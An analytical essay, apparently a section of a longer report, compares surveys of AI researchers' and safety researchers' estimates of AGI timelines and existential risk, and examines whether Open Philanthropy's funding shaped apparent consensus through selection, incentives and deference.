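Toby Ord ran an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, when the institute was receiving money from Open Philanthropy. He and seven other well-known staff members each drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was by each future year, without seeing one another's curves. Their median years were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's own was 2034, as was the group's median.

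That is 16 years earlier than the date Cotra published in 2020 and 26 years earlier than the one Karnofsky published in 2021, though Cotra and Karnofsky were forecasting transformative AI. Ord released the numbers in December 2025 because Yudkowsky had accused effective altruists at Oxford of sharing Open Philanthropy's long timelines. The numbers are good evidence that Yudkowsky was wrong about this group's timelines, but they don't refute his complaint about risk, since Ord's published estimate of existential risk from AI was 10 percent.

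Ord thinks the dates have held up well. They resemble what people in his circles expect now, but 2034 hasn't arrived, so nobody can say yet whether they were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a tendency, found in a small set of past predictions, for forecasters to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. This tendency could also explain the resemblance, since 2034 was 17 years ahead in 2017.

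MIRI's researchers disagreed far more with Open Philanthropy's published risk estimate of about 5 percent. The five who identified themselves in Bensinger's survey gave a median answer of 70 percent to the question about AI systems doing something other than what people intended. Open Philanthropy had been funding MIRI for almost five years by then, but this hadn't brought their median close to its own estimate.

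### AI safety researchers

Among all respondents to Bensinger's survey, the median answer was 30 percent for that question and 20 percent for the one about too little research. Answers ranged from about 2 percent to above 95 percent. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10 percent to a claim much like the one about research. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58 percent) did. He reported that this counted against his prediction.

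Another careful survey of roughly the same small field, run within months of the first, found a figure a third as high. It asked 75 people, many from the same organisations, for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10 percent, even though the question included people misusing AI as well as AI going wrong by itself. Bensinger noticed that respondents had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The samples also differed. MIRI employees made up 19 percent of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2 percent in the other one.

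Evidence on timelines is thinner. In 2023 a commenter in a forum discussion of Davidson's model had the impression that Open Philanthropy and the average funder expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did. The commenter guessed that about 70 percent of safety researchers would put the training requirement for AGI between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, while Davidson's default was about 10³⁶. If the researchers' estimates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one in 200 would be that high.

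The commenter had no survey to back this up, but suggested a plausible reason why funders might ignore such a gap. Funders might assume that people go into safety research because they already believe bigger models will soon lead to AGI, and so discount their views. The commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to find out what the disagreement was about, and meanwhile to spend part of its budget as if the researchers were right.

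Bensinger had a different impression in 2022. He thought the two camps were very close, because Cotra's median was then 18 years away and the last person from MIRI he had asked said 14. Cotra's figure was about 1.3 times the MIRI person's, but Karnofsky's median of 2060 was 38 years away, or 2.7 times. Both impressions could therefore be accurate, depending on which employee represents the funder.

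### The summit survey of 2026

The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The organisers surveyed attendees shortly before the event, in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

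| | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only about 6 percent of the variation. Some of the rest comes from how people read the question. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent and permanent disempowerment much higher, but wasn't sure disempowerment would make the future bad. Others counted disempowerment only if human values lost their influence.

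These numbers fit what Oehlsen and Rosenfeld wrote in 2026, but the attendees' priorities differ from Coefficient's spending. The survey let them name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance came near the top, while technical safety research, a large part of Coefficient's AI giving, came tenth of fourteen, with 15 percent choosing it. This isn't necessarily a conflict, because some attendees may have left technical research off the list because Coefficient already pays for so much of it. Still, an outsider can infer little about whether a funder agrees with the group's priorities from the fact that it shares their probability estimates.

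One critic of a survey for a meeting about existential risk objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by its prominent members, and then presented the results as the view of leaders in AI safety. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event drew heavily on one cluster, but said this seemed fair given the meeting's topic. The organiser also doubted that the memos had changed many answers, because attendees' votes soon determined which memos got the most attention and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any.

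Another researcher thought this reply missed the point, since several groups worry about existential risk without belonging to that cluster:

- MIRI and people who think like it
- Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions will interact
- people around Anthropic, who are more favourable to racing ahead

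A researcher listed five groups, and an attendee thought that "2.5 of these 5" had decent representation. The researcher cared more about whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the majority view from each group than about headcount.

The missing people could move the medians either way. More guests from MIRI would probably raise the risk estimate, and more academics would probably lower it. It is clearer that the survey understates how much people disagree. Half of the attendees' dates for AGI fall within a five-year span, which is narrow for such an uncertain question.

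Who chooses to attend an event can skew a sample as much as who is invited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what people at a talk at Harvard thought before the speakers began. On a question adapted from a survey of AI researchers, the audience's median was between 40 and 60 percent, while the researchers' was 5 percent. The wording and format differed slightly, and AI had improved in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap must come from who chose to attend.

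### AI researchers at large

That 5 percent comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers 2,778 people gave in an October 2023 survey. All of them had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) also covers a similar survey from 2022.

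AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked other researchers nearly the same question about every occupation, and their answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, don't know why they aren't, though the two sets of questions differed in other small ways.

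The form of the answer also affected the estimates. Researchers who named the year by which the machines would have a 50 percent chance of existing gave dates about 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. A funder with a median of 2040 and another with a median of 2057 could therefore both say they agreed with AI researchers.

The survey also had three versions of a question about extinction, and each researcher answered one of them.

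| What the researcher gave a probability for | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome, caused by AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet it got the highest median estimate. The estimates were not carefully worked out, so it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 5 and 10 percent as meaningful. But they show that a large share of AI researchers don't dismiss the danger.

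At first sight, a University College London survey points the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had posted papers on AI to a preprint server. Most worked in universities. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent gave an answer about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Most respondents (87 percent) thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

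O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on long-term dangers. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and for asking about extinction in terms that exclude other ways of thinking about risk.

The two results are compatible, however. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of researchers said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London question lets each person name one worry, so it can't show how many take extinction seriously as a second or third. Some closely related answers are also counted separately, with alignment and control accounting for another 4 percent, superintelligent or sentient systems for 2 percent and disempowerment for 1 percent. Adding these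 brings the share to about 10 percent, or a little less if some people's answers fell into two categories.

The survey is better evidence about priorities. A funder who spends most of their AI money on preventing a takeover is working on a problem that few AI researchers would rank first. That choice can still be reasonable, because funders look for neglected problems, and governments and companies already give plenty of attention to most of the concerns that researchers rank higher.

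*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey, of 111 people, but shows more clearly where safety researchers and other AI researchers disagree. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and about one in ten responded. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

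| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

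All three groups thought that researchers should be concerned, but most of the sample doubted that existing methods could lead to AGI, an assumption behind most of the forecasts Open Philanthropy published. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a separate survey in which 76 percent of 475 members of a leading AI association thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The averages for safety researchers are unreliable because the group made up only 9 percent of Field's sample, about ten people at most. Most of them had also taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which paid for the survey.

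Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. About 63 percent of participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who find an argument silly rarely read more about it. Field also had everyone read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of the scepticism, the passages should have had more effect, though a few pages may have been too little to change opinions.

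### Who paid for the evidence

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds both helped finance AI Impacts, so a funder with strong views about AI risk paid for some of the best-known evidence that other people share its concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints about this funding and about the AI Impacts survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and some told researchers to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face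 pointed out that the venues used to recruit participants didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace answered the charge of pleasing funders in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by writing that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so there was little reason to flatter anyone. That defence is weak, since the money may have been easy to find because funders liked the work. She also pointed out that much of the money went to paying researchers about $50 each to respond, so that the sample wouldn't consist only of people who cared about the topic. It would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then deliberately reintroduce it.

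Her evidence about who responded is stronger:

- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk.
- About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so the extinction questions didn't drive many sceptics away.
- Among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk was still 5 percent.

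The last result matters most because it means an influx of worried respondents can't explain the 5 percent. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it. But the result doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, since someone who has never thought about a question may give a small number just to be polite.

Grace also considers her survey's methods better than the London survey's, citing response rates of 15 percent for hers and 4 percent for the other. O'Donovan and colleagues put the London survey's rate at 7.6 percent because they count everyone who started it, while the 4 percent counts only the responses they kept. The 15 percent counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6 percent is the fairer comparison. Most of the researchers contacted for each survey never replied, so their views are unknown.

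A funder can affect how the field's views appear by deciding which questions get asked, even if it doesn't influence the answers. Open Philanthropy's grants helped AI Impacts ask thousands of researchers about extinction, and the survey made headlines. The London team wanted to make AI research more democratic, and found researchers worried about misuse, jobs and the power of technology companies. Both surveys may be honest, but someone who read only the first would get a very different impression of the field from someone who read only the second.

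### How money could produce agreement

Selection can make a funded field agree with its funder even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent and half at 20 percent, and that the more worried half are nine times as likely to go into safety research. Nine in ten safety researchers will then put the risk at 20 percent. If a funder is also three times as likely to support these researchers, perhaps because their proposals make more sense to it, 96 percent of its grantees will give that estimate. A survey of the grantees would then find a near-consensus, which the funder could cite to support its own view.

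Nobody in the example has to be dishonest, and most of the selection happens before a funder sees an application. A commenter on the summit survey observed that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. People who care mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to a summit on existential security.

Incentives could have a similar effect. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky attributed the agreement he saw around Open Philanthropy to selection combined with researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered". He didn't estimate how much each contributed.

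Open Philanthropy's own staff answered 6, 35 and 50 percent to the same question, so grantees who wanted to please the funder would have had trouble knowing which estimate to give. They could still have learned which answers to avoid, such as that the risk is nearly zero or that technical research is hopeless.

People sometimes adjust their estimates to suit an audience. One participant in the discussion of Bensinger's survey had given unusually low probabilities of early AI to people who might find high ones off-putting, and noticed only after the second such conversation. The same person had felt uneasy about putting 65 percent in an anonymous survey where they expected respected effective altruists to put 10 percent. It seems they worried more about looking strange than about losing a grant.

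If that were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed ones. Bensinger's anonymous survey fits this prediction. Someone who kept a list of about 15 earlier estimates, many by people at the same organisations, found that the survey's average was roughly the fourth highest. But the same person knew of three other anonymous surveys with lower results, so the pattern isn't consistent.

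Shah, who worked at CHAI while Open Philanthropy was funding it, remembers the funder trying to avoid this problem. He asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person refused to give it in case grantees changed their own views to match. Shah found this frustrating. He argued that he and his colleagues were very opinionated and wouldn't adopt a funder's beliefs without questioning them.

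The story is some evidence against deliberate pressure, at least in that case. It doesn't show how well the precaution worked, because anyone at CHAI could read Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. Shah concedes that some researchers may have conformed anyway.

Some grantees have publicly disagreed with Open Philanthropy, in both directions. MIRI thinks the danger is far greater than Open Philanthropy estimated in its reports. In 2025 Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, published an essay by Ege Erdil that argued for multi-decade timelines, while the funder's own leaders were coming to expect AI sooner. The timing suggests that Epoch AI was not mainly trying to please its funder. But both organisations are well known and have other supporters. A young researcher applying for a first grant has much more to lose by disagreeing, and if that researcher decided not to write a critical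 essay, nobody else would know.

Even people with no financial motive or fear may adopt an estimate because they admire whoever made it and don't have time to check the argument. Shah thinks some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but mostly because its staff had a reputation for thinking well. He sees just as much deference to Yudkowsky among people close to MIRI, and believes both groups underestimate how much they defer.

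Deference makes a survey less informative than its size suggests. If the errors in n people's estimates all have the same spread, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The 59 people in the summit survey are equivalent to about nine independent opinions if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and only two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but people who read the same memos and discuss them at the same events are unlikely to make independent mistakes. So when Coefficient's leaders and the summit's attendees agree, their combined opinion is only slightly stronger evidence than either group's alone.

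### Agreeing with the field and being right

A funder that disagrees with most AI researchers may still be right. Epoch AI describes the forecasters whose predictions for 2025 were fairly accurate on several tests. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Those views are common in AI safety but would be unusual at a machine learning conference. The forecasters' short-range accuracy is a reason to take their timelines seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for their views on extinction.

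The wider field's dates are a weak standard for judging a funder's, because many experts would disagree with whichever estimate the funder chose. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. The combined answer gave a 50 percent chance within 27 years. In a 2025 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at only 30 percent.

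AI researchers revise their forecasts when AI surprises them. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, their estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. As of October 2025, AI Impacts had not released the results of its 2024 survey, so any claim about what AI researchers at large believe in 2026 relies on answers given before most of the recent progress.

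In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extremely bad outcomes. This stability could mean that researchers have a settled view, or that they write 5 percent when they think something is possible but can't work out how likely it is.
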